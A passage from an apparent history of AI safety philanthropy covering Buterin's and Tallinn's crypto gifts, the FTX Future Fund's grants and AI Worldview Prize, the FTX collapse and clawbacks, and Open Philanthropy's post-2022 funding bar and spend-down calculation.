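MIRI could use at most $6.9 million of the $20 million in 2021, because the anonymous donor allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

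The dollar value of Buterin's gift depended heavily on its timing. Each ether was worth about $4,170 when he made the gift. At that year's low of $718, the same gift would have been worth $754,000.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a much harder asset to sell. Buterin's $665 million gift to FLI consisted of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and whose anonymous creator had sent him half of all the coins. The recorded value of such a gift is the number of coins multiplied by the market price, but a large sale can lower that price before the seller has finished. Fortune (2021) similarly questioned how much of Buterin's gift to Covid relief in India the recipients could turn into supplies.

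Tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. Subtracting that loss from the gift's recorded value leaves about $541 million, close to FLI's year-end net assets of $537.1 million. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. If nearly all of these losses came from the gift or from investments bought with it, the gift was ultimately worth about $390 million, or 59% of its recorded value.

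FLI soon passed most of that money to other charities, granting them $372.7 million in 2022 and ending the year with net assets of $11.6 million. It spent only $6.3 million that year on its own programmes and administration. It is impossible to say how much of the granted money reached AI safety without knowing what the other charities did with it. Some may still support FLI indirectly. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reports that an endowment covered most of its $17 million spending in 2024, but FLI's own net assets at the start of that year were only $1.2 million, so another charity probably holds the endowment.

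In its filings, FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, only $5.5 million of which came from donors other than Buterin. The $25 million that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes for FLI is therefore probably part of Buterin's $665 million, so adding the two would probably double-count it.

### Donors' fortunes

The table gives approximate prices around the dates of these grants and gifts. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

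| Date | Grant or gift | Meta share | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | | $205 | $7,200 | $130 |
| End of 2020 | | $273 | $29,000 | $740 |
| End of January 2021 | CHAI renewal | $258 | $33,000 | $1,300 |
| Mid-May 2021 | Gifts to MIRI | $305 | $50,000 | $4,200 |
| End of August 2021 | CSET renewal | $379 | $47,000 | $3,400 |
| End of 2021 | | $336 | $46,000 | $3,700 |
| End of April 2022 | Deep learning awards | $200 | $38,000 | $2,700 |

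Tallinn had pledged to give a minimum amount each year that depended on the price of ether. He reported $22 million in grants for 2021, when the pledge required $14.4 million. This included $1.9 million to organisations that would pass it on to others. The same formula required $42 million in 2024, when the lowest price of ether was $2,100. *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* reports that he gave $51 million that year.

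As prices rose, Tallinn's wealth grew faster than the field's ability to assess applications. He wrote that SFF's process alone could not handle the amounts he would owe if ether kept its value, and that he had another large charitable project under way.

The link is much weaker for Open Philanthropy. Meta's share price rose 23% during 2021, while Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes rose far more. Moskovitz also owned a large part of Asana, whose shares went from about $30 to $75 that year, so Meta's price understates his gains. But Karnofsky and Berger did not cite the donors' wealth as a reason for the doubling plan, and Open Philanthropy made the deep learning awards after Meta's shares had fallen 40% in four months.

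## 2022 to October: the FTX Future Fund and the peak of giving

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried entered the field with a cryptocurrency fortune and much larger plans than Tallinn's. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) promised in *Announcing the Future Fund* to distribute at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, who had decided as a student to earn as much as he could and give it away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed.

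AI was one of about ten areas of interest, and by June it had received 15% of the money. At that share, the planned range would have put between $15 million and $150 million into AI safety in a single year. The upper figure is twice what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety in 2022.

The fund started with a team of four and no specialists. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the Redwood Research grants. When a reader asked what the fund would add, since Open Philanthropy did not seem short of money, Beckstead replied that the two had very similar worldviews, and that he hoped new ways of finding grants would start projects that would not otherwise exist. The Future Fund is therefore only weak evidence that a second large donor had independently decided AI deserved more money.

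### How the fund chose its grants

The first of the fund's three methods was regranting, in which it gave other people budgets and let them choose the grantees. The Future Fund began with 21 part-time regrantors and had more than 100 by early April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked the regrantors' proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. An investigation at Open Philanthropy typically took one to three months.

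Regrantors earned more if they made more or better grants, and part of their pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started. The fund was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruism funders already supported. Both rules encouraged regrantors to look for new people and projects.

The second method was an open call, which ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, or 4%. First reviewers gave about 20% of applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of those, which works out at about 61 of the 69 grants.

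Staff also made grants to projects they already knew about. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments by mid-June, worth about $132 million. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, which do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Method | All awards | Total amount | AI awards | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
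| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

Regrantors directed more than half of the fund's AI money, although they controlled less than a quarter of its total grantmaking. They put about 35% of their money into AI, compared with 7% for staff. A $5 million grant to Ought explains part of the gap, but without it the regrantors' share would still be 23%. The fund's AI budget depended heavily on whom it invited as regrantors and which projects they happened to find.

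The fund was most pleased with regranting. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of the grants went to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about. The open call took about twice as long as planned. Beckstead and his colleagues had hoped it would attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or working on the fund's areas of interest. One commenter thought three weeks was too short for a newcomer with a full-time job to develop a proposal.

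### The AI safety grants

By June the fund had made 76 AI awards, compared with Open Philanthropy's 47 for the whole of 2022. They averaged about $260,000, against $1.5 million at Open Philanthropy. These are some of the larger and better-documented ones:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on language models |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Alignment theory in the mathematics department |
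| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | A repeat of a 2016 survey of AI researchers' forecasts |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for finding hidden behaviour in neural networks |

The fund counted Levine's application as one of the open call's few notable successes in attracting AI alignment projects it might not otherwise have considered. Regrantors also made more than 20 smaller grants, of $3,000 to $20,000, for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

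Several awards are hard to classify. Ought was building Elicit, a product for researchers of all kinds, but the fund justified the grant as alignment research because Elicit breaks a task into steps that people can check, which might help them supervise more capable systems. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for work on AI policy and skilled immigration, and the Public Editor Project received $500,000 to label misinformation with the help of machine learning. Lightcone Infrastructure, which served AI safety researchers alongside people working on other subjects, received $2 million. If the fund counted the immigration and misinformation grants in its AI total, removing them would lower it by $1.5 million. Adding the Lightcone grant would raise the total by $2 million, and neither change would exceed 10%.

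The later total is less certain. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the fund's AI safety grants at $32 million by the start of August, an increase of $12 million in about six weeks. Lokmat Times' *FTX seeks to recover donations made by exchange and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund had committed more than $160 million to over 110 nonprofits by the end of September. If that figure is comparable with the $132 million in June, AI received roughly 40% of the new money, compared with 15% up to June. The fund may have turned towards AI, but it is at least as likely that the overview's AI safety total includes grants the fund had filed under other categories.

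The New York Times gave a similar figure, about $30 million, but probably from the same published grant lists. Those lists could change; in September, a reader noticed that the fund's website no longer showed a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship that had been there on 31 August. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that Bankman-Fried gave $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. That would be a fifth of McAleese's total, though some of it may have come after his cut-off date.

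### The stake in Anthropic

According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the New York Times' reporting, FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million bought a stake in Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021. *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026), a blog post, puts the stake at 13.56%. These figures imply a valuation of about $3.7 billion, but the post gives $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

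Including FTX's investment in Anthropic would raise the four funders' 2022 total from $115 million to $615 million, but there are good reasons to leave it out. FTX received shares it could later sell, whereas a grant to Ought gave the fund nothing to sell. Anthropic was also free to spend the money on building and selling AI models. McAleese already counts Anthropic's safety researchers as company spending, so adding the investment to his other figures would count some of their work twice.

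The Future Fund's own $132 million also included investments. It put $10 million into HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, and $1 million into Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Neither company did AI safety work, so these investments count toward the fund's total but not its AI share.

### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It thought its interest in the subject depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined closely enough. The fund wrote that the whole concern might be "a misguided sideshow", that AI might deserve even more attention, or that it might be supporting the wrong kind of work.

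Under the contest's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist once, for every job a person can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that changed the world as profoundly in another way would also count. The fund then published three probabilities and the changes to them that would win $500,000.

| Claim | Current estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
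|---|---|---|---|
| If someone develops AGI by 2070, loss of control of it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The top prize of $1.5 million was for moving either of the first two estimates to below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions, and another $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. It guaranteed only six smaller prizes, worth $195,000 altogether. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events, could award further prizes if it thought the fund had judged its critics unfairly.

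The estimates were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of his colleagues or the donors. He described his forecast for AGI as a curve that starts about twice as high as it ends in 2100. If the yearly chance falls in a straight line from 1.0% to 0.5%, it adds up to 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, which matches the table, and to about 41% by 2070. Multiplying that 41% by 15% gives a 6% chance of both AGI and catastrophe by 2070.

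Carlsmith's 2021 report gave a similar result, 5%, from quite different inputs. He gave a higher chance than Beckstead, 65%, that the necessary AI systems would be possible by 2070, but only an 8% chance of catastrophe if they were, about half of Beckstead's figure. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because Carlsmith's systems did not have to be able to do every job. To win $500,000 on the first question, a contestant had to persuade the fund to adopt a figure that would put Beckstead's estimate of the overall risk below about 3% or above about 14%.

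These were large changes, but Cotra, a well-known forecaster, was already past a threshold. Her August update put the median date for transformative AI at about 2040, which implies a chance of more than 50% by 2043. Beckstead knew that her timelines had become shorter but kept his own estimate at 20%. He wrote that he was too impressed by progress in deep learning to rule out AGI within 5 to 10 years, but had not seen an argument for such an early date strong enough to move him far from his other models. Those models came largely from the Open Philanthropy reports by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, so the research influenced both of the field's largest grantmakers in 2022.

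The prize is the clearest case in these years of a funder saying in advance which beliefs about timelines and risk would affect its grants. The fund wrote that a better answer "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars". It did not publish a budget for each answer, and how its grants would change is not always obvious. A much earlier date for AGI, for example, could justify spending faster or make slow investments such as doctoral training less useful.

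FTX failed before the contest closed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a successor with $225,000 in prizes, slightly more than the Future Fund's guaranteed minimum. A first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to a forecasting tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

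### The other funders in 2022

Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It had planned to recommend about $800 million, but lowered that target midway through the year after share prices fell. The cut mainly affected GiveWell's recommended charities, which received $350 million instead of a planned $500 million.

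AI safety accounts for little of the $250 million increase in Open Philanthropy's giving. GiveWell's charities received $50 million more than in 2021, and the competition for other foundations' grant programmes allocated $150 million. If Open Philanthropy counted all $150 million in its 2022 total, its other work, including AI, grew by about $50 million. AI's share of the total fell from at least 17% in 2021 to 11% in 2022.

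Berger nevertheless described a significant expansion of longtermist grants, and open calls led to hundreds of awards to individuals and small projects, including scholarships, university courses and the deep learning awards. Much of this money counted as community growth rather than AI. Together, the two categories came to about $145 million, or 22% of all the money Open Philanthropy recommended that year.

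Open Philanthropy's AI grants also supported some small teams directly. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment (2022)* records $463,693 over 18 months for projects led by Ethan Perez on how language models can behave in ways their developers don't intend. Open Philanthropy hired 38 people after its previous annual review, more than the 30 it had planned, and nearly doubled its staff.

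In 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reportedly gave about $2.2 million to the Alignment Research Center and about $1.3 million to Redwood Research, together more than half of its AI safety grants that year. The larger funders also supported both groups, with the Future Fund giving the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million and Open Philanthropy giving Redwood $10.7 million.

Demand for small grants grew quickly. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, according to Bergal (2023). Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that LTFF paid out $12.16 million across all causes from January 2022 to April 2023, in 327 grants averaging $37,000 each. The fund accepted 37% of applications, or half of those it did not reject immediately, and the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

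### Was there too much money?

Some people in effective altruism were uncomfortable with the new money. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022), Nathan Young wrote that he had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, and found it surreal that he could now apply for a salary five times as high.

A month later, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) made two criticisms of the spending. The first was that outsiders could see it as wasteful and self-serving, which might put off the people the movement wanted to recruit. The second was that the money gave people a personal reason to adopt longtermist beliefs and made the movement depend more on the judgement of a few grantmakers. Rosenfeld still thought the spending was probably very good overall and was not sure that his concerns justified much change.

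Other critics worried about applicants who did not share the movement's aims. In one post, preserved by Longterm Wiki, a critic complained of "resume padders" and of online groups that taught people how to win grants. The critic gave the example of the Atlas Fellowship, which offered high school students $50,000 and had received $5 million from the Future Fund. The critic had only heard about the groups, so the post is evidence that the fear and the incentive existed, but not of how often anyone cheated. William MacAskill, a member of the fund's team, also wrote in May about ways the extra money could do harm.

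On 10 May, in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) called concerns about spending too quickly reasonable but denied that the fund was careless. A staff member or regrantor proposed a grant. Another staff member looked for warning signs and, where necessary, asked colleagues to review legal risks, publicity and effects on other funders. Technical experts examined some proposals, a second staff member had to endorse each one, and someone else gave final approval. Checks on regrants focused on possible harm. Two people had reviewed each open-call application, and two or more further experts had reviewed most of the successful ones.

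Beckstead also wrote that the fund had not paid for much community building and was not the main funder of most of the spending that people were criticising. The second claim is more convincing than the first. Open Philanthropy awarded $72.5 million for longtermist community growth in 2022, while the Future Fund had given $34 million to effective altruism by mid-June. But that $34 million was the most the fund had given to any area, and it included about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

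The sharpest exchange was about feedback. Beckstead said that the fund could not explain its decisions to over 1,600 rejected applicants without neglecting other work. Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, doubted that a team too busy to explain its decisions could assess so many applications well in two weeks. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that giving feedback would leave less time to judge projects. He wrote that he would probably prefer a 20% chance of funding without feedback to a 10% chance with it, though other people might not. Another commenter, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, pointed out that choosing a reason from a prepared list would take very little time, and Wiblin agreed that this would probably be fine.

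The fund's own figures give some support to both sides. A 4% acceptance rate does not suggest low standards, though most of the rejected applications had little to do with the fund's aims. By mid-June, regrantors had used only about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, and over half had made no grants, so they were not spending money simply because they had it. But Beckstead and colleagues estimated that, without deferring to the regrantor's judgement, they would have been happy to make only about 80% of the regrants by value. The remaining 20% comes to roughly $6 million. Some of that may have been well spent, since regranting was meant to fund things the staff would miss.

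None of these figures measures what the grants achieved. One reader suggested comparing projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly missed it, which would show what difference the money made. This would have required a few years of results, and the fund was open for only nine months.

Few people in the discussion questioned the source of the money. On 13 May, Peter Wildeford asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could also damage effective altruism. In September his comment ranked eighth of 16 by readers' votes, and nobody from the fund had answered it.

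## November 2022: the collapse of FTX and what it undid

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw money that the exchange no longer had, because much of it had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022). In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about whether the businesses behind the fund were legitimate. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

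FTX and most of its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. West Realm Shires, the parent company of FTX's American exchange, filed on 14 November, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected many of the FTX Foundation's grantees to turn to it for help. Within days it paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community growth. Karnofsky said in its statement that with more projects to choose from, Open Philanthropy would have to fund a smaller share of them. He did not yet know whether this would affect many projects or only a few, and hoped to find out in about a month.

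During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still honour its existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption at its main grantees, and make urgent grants, especially small ones, that were very likely to meet a higher standard. Applicants could keep applying, but staff would not assess most applications until the pause ended.

Open Philanthropy made at least one large AI grant that month, giving the Center for AI Safety $5,160,000 in general support (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, 2022). This was about 7% of Open Philanthropy's AI awards for the year. The record gives only the month, so staff may have approved the grant before FTX failed.

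Some readers of Karnofsky's statement thought Open Philanthropy should spend more over the next year. One argued that the field still had the same people, ideas and capacity to assess projects, so each extra dollar should now do more good than usual. He suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. Another reader replied that some FTX-funded projects had never been worth funding, and that three months of money to help people move on might be better than another year of support.

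These arguments are compatible with a higher funding bar. If a funder pays for the best projects first and the total budget shrinks, the last project it can afford is better than before. An additional dollar therefore does more good, but a weak project is less likely to be funded. The unresolved question was how much Open Philanthropy should draw on its savings to soften the shock.

### How clawbacks work

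A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes recover money the company paid out before the bankruptcy and share it among creditors. US law gives the estate two main ways to recover such payments.

Under the 90-day rule, the estate can recover payments the company made on existing debts in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from repaying its favourite creditors in full and leaving nothing for the rest. For FTX, the 90 days began on about 13 August 2022. A grant payment could fall under this rule if FTX already had a binding obligation to make it.

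The estate can also recover "fraudulent transfers" from the two years before the filing, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It can do so by showing that the company meant to defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and did not receive reasonable value in return. Charities are particularly vulnerable to the second claim because a donor usually receives nothing of financial value for a gift. The estate could therefore still try to recover a grant from March 2022, although that grant was safer than one from September.

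The source of the money also mattered. The FTX Foundation was not among the bankrupt companies at first, but some grantees had received their money from Alameda or other companies that were. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described an "onslaught of questions" from people worried about clawbacks. She could not give most of them legal advice, because Open Philanthropy was her only client.

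The estate had two years after the bankruptcy filing to sue, and that deadline passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline.

### What grantees returned

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided early to return its whole $1.25 million grant. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law did not require repayment. ARC had spent little of it and had other supporters willing to replace the money. It returned the grant in 2024, after deducting legal and administrative costs.

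Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and LTFF, made a far larger payment. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX asked the court in November 2023 to approve a settlement with the American charity. The following month, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the two charities had together paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019.

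Only a small part of this money was for AI safety. Most of the American charity's share had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and about $750,000 had been for LTFF. The settlement used money from FTX and from other donors who had agreed to contribute to it, so LTFF did not have to raise another $750,000.

Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly because the collapse had made the drawbacks of sharing one legal structure clearer. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud at FTX.

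The Center for AI Safety did not settle so quickly. FTX had paid it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, so some probably fell within the 90 days. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the estate said the center had refused to account for the money voluntarily, and that a phone call in August 2023 and emails in October had not resolved the matter. In October 2023, the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain documents. That request does not show that the center repaid anything.

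In May 2024 the FTX estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, its parent charity the Center for Applied Rationality, and the FTX Foundation. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as a claim for fraudulent transfers. The estate identified six payments made between March and October 2022, three of them in the 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

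Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and, according to Habryka, had spent or contractually committed almost all of it before FTX failed. He said the estate had rejected an offer of a large part of Lightcone's remaining assets. He had also tried to raise money for repayment, but Open Philanthropy declined to contribute.

Habryka had distrusted Bankman-Fried before the collapse. In the comments on the resignation post, he explained that he took the grants partly because doing so left Open Philanthropy and other funders with more money for better uses. When FTX failed, Lightcone had to ask those funders for more money.

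By May 2024, the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), an independent review ordered by the bankruptcy court. Effective Ventures' payment equals 38% of that sum. The lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 donations, pursued the largest first, and concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in, according to the examiner's description, which Molly quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. Molly still knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

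Small grantees could have trouble returning the money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is an account by a freelance researcher who received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and had spent about four-fifths of it when FTX failed. She ignored one email from the estate because it looked like a scam, and never heard from it again. After the deadline for lawsuits had passed, she spent months offering the estate the unspent money but got no reply, so she planned to give it to a food charity. She thought people should keep what they had already earned or spent. A commenter objected that this made more sense for individuals, who had given up other paid work, than for charities, whose purpose was to do the work anyway.

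Some university researchers were left without money they had been promised, while others were trying to return grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

### How much AI safety lost

Accounts of the collapse often mention $160 million, but they disagree about whether that was the amount the Future Fund had promised or the amount it failed to pay. The Wall Street Journal described it as the amount committed to nonprofits by the end of September. The resignation post gives no figure but refers to "many committed grants", which means that some grantees had not been paid.

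Court filings and settlements show that some grantees had been paid. Effective Ventures, the Center for AI Safety, ARC and Lightcone had received about $38.5 million between them. Some of that may have come from other parts of FTX, but the total is too large for all $160 million in grants to have been unpaid. The $160 million must therefore be the total promised, and the unpaid part was smaller.

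No public document divides the AI safety grants into paid and unpaid. The table roughly divides the $32 million that McAleese counted by the start of August 2022.

| Type of money | AI safety estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and kept | $15.5 million to $22 million | What remains of the $32 million |
| Paid and returned | $2 million to $8.5 million | ARC and LTFF, with or without the Center for AI Safety |
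| Promised and never paid | $8 million | Assumes a quarter of the total was unpaid |
| Expected in later years | $32 million a year | Assumes giving at the 2022 level |

The assumption that a quarter was unpaid is a guess based on timing. The fund had made about $132 million of its grants and investments across all causes by mid-June, nearly five months before it closed. Open Philanthropy's typical grantee waits one or two months for payment. If the Future Fund was similarly quick, most of the unpaid money was for its newest grants or for later instalments of older ones. The payments to Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety continued over several months, so instalments may have been common. The loss was $3.2 million if a tenth was unpaid and $16 million if half was.

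The low estimate for returned money includes ARC's full grant and all of LTFF's $750,000, although ARC deducted its costs and LTFF also worked on other risks. The high estimate assumes that the Center for AI Safety eventually returned its entire $6.5 million. Other AI safety groups may be among the 50 nonprofits that repaid money, which would raise both estimates.

On these assumptions, between $10 million and $16.5 million of the AI safety money promised in 2022 was never paid or had to be returned. Subtracting it lowers the four funders' total for the year from $115 million to between $98.5 million and $105 million, still well above the known total for 2019.

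The loss of expected future funding was much larger. Three more years at the 2022 level would have brought AI safety $96 million, roughly six to ten times what grantees failed to receive or had to return. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the fund had made no promise about later years and had given only a very wide range for 2022. It also counts money that was never really available, since the fund's wealth depended on a company that was taking its customers' deposits. But people had made plans around that money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes someone its author knew who had left a job and moved to another country, assuming FTX's support would continue.

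### Open Philanthropy's new bar

The pause lasted until around the end of 2022. About a month later, Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* described how the organization had set a new funding bar.

Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from funders connected with FTX. For any two grants, they asked which they would choose if they could make only one. Team leaders ranked their own teams' grants, using rough estimates of impact and judgement, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Staff sometimes split a large grant, since the first $1 million for a project might be far more useful than the next.

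Karnofsky's team then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist dollars from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of how much would have qualified. He did not mean that the other 45% had been bad grants, or expect total longtermist giving to fall, because so many good projects now lacked another funder. The 55% therefore measures how selective Open Philanthropy became, not a 45% budget cut.

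Several grantees, including Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities, said they would be happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their tiers. Others warned that readers would treat a judgement about one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation. Without the list, outsiders could not tell which AI projects fell below the bar, or whether AI projects did better than those in biosecurity and community growth.

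### The spend-down calculation

To decide what it could afford, Open Philanthropy estimated how much it could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. It assumed that investments would earn 5% a year after inflation. If spending stays constant, the share of the original capital that a funder can spend each year is:

annual share = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years. For 20 years, 1.05^−20 is 0.377, so the share is 0.05 / 0.623, or 8.0%. For 50 years it is 5.5%.

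Suppose a fund starts with $100 million and spends $8.02 million at the end of each year. In the first year it earns $5 million, which leaves it with about $97 million. The next year's return is slightly smaller, so the capital falls a little faster. After 10 years the fund has about $62 million left, and after 20 it has nothing. If it spent only $5 million a year, it would never run out of money.

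The difference between 20 and 50 years is only 2.5 percentage points, because a fund meant to last longer has to rely mostly on its returns. Open Philanthropy therefore needed only a rough idea of how long its money should last, but it did need to know how much of the capital was for longtermist work. It assumed between 30% and 50%. About 30% of its giving up to the end of 2022 had gone to that work.

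Karnofsky wrote that under the new bar, spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate, which implies that Open Philanthropy was spending about 4% of its capital a year. At a 5% return, the capital would keep growing until spending rose. He expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the capital for a few years, and wanted to keep money available to fund them.

In principle, Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate the value of every present and future grant, then fund anything better than the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had seen several attempts at this, but none had produced advice he trusted more than his informal judgement.

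### Falling assets and the loss of FTX

Berger later reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. Meta's shares fell by 64% that year, from $336 to $120, but Open Philanthropy said that Meta was a smaller part of its donors' wealth than some people assumed. Much of the fall came before November and had nothing to do with FTX.

If a funder spends a fixed percentage of its capital each year, halving its capital halves its annual spending. Giving longtermist work a larger share could make up for much of that work's loss. For example, a 30% share of $100 in capital is $30. If the capital fell to $50, a 30% share would be $15, but a 50% share would be $25.

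The loss of FTX increased the number of projects asking Open Philanthropy for money. Open Philanthropy recommended about $650 million across all causes in 2022. If 30% of this was for longtermist work, that came to $195 million. The Future Fund had promised about $160 million by the end of September, bringing the two funders' total to $355 million. If Open Philanthropy kept spending $195 million and had to support both funders' projects, it could cover roughly 55% of the total.

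This matches Karnofsky's 55% partly by luck, since his figure covered only Open Philanthropy's own grants. If 40% of the $650 million had been longtermist, the result would be 62%. But the calculation shows that the loss of the Future Fund was large enough to explain a much higher bar for funding, even if Open Philanthropy did not cut its own spending.

The fall in assets explains why Open Philanthropy did not take over all of the Future Fund's grants. If $195 million was about 4% of its longtermist capital after the fall, it would have been about 2% before. Paying for all $355 million would have required spending 3.6% of that capital a year before the fall and 7.3% after it, which is close to the 20-year limit and leaves almost no room for growth.

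The order of events also suggests that both losses mattered. When share prices fell in mid-2022, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for global health, but it did not announce a general pause in longtermist grants until FTX failed. In November, Karnofsky cited both losses, along with the growing number of people seeking longtermist funding. FTX's failure determined when the longtermist bar rose, and the fall in assets made the increase larger.

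### Rescue grants and smaller funders

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost money, and records $753,162 in grants to help individuals among them change careers. This is less than 0.5% of what the Future Fund had promised, but it excludes grants to affected organisations, which were recorded separately. The records do not give a combined total, so it is unclear how much of the unpaid money Open Philanthropy replaced.

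LTFF also raised its bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard, the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The estimate assumes that the fund's managers had scored applications consistently. It is also a share of grants, while Open Philanthropy's 55% is a share of dollars, so the two figures do not show which funder raised its bar more.

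Applications to LTFF were still rising, reaching 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023, the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met even its new bar, and sought at least $10 million for the coming year. Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 from small donors over six months, up to $3.5 million in total.

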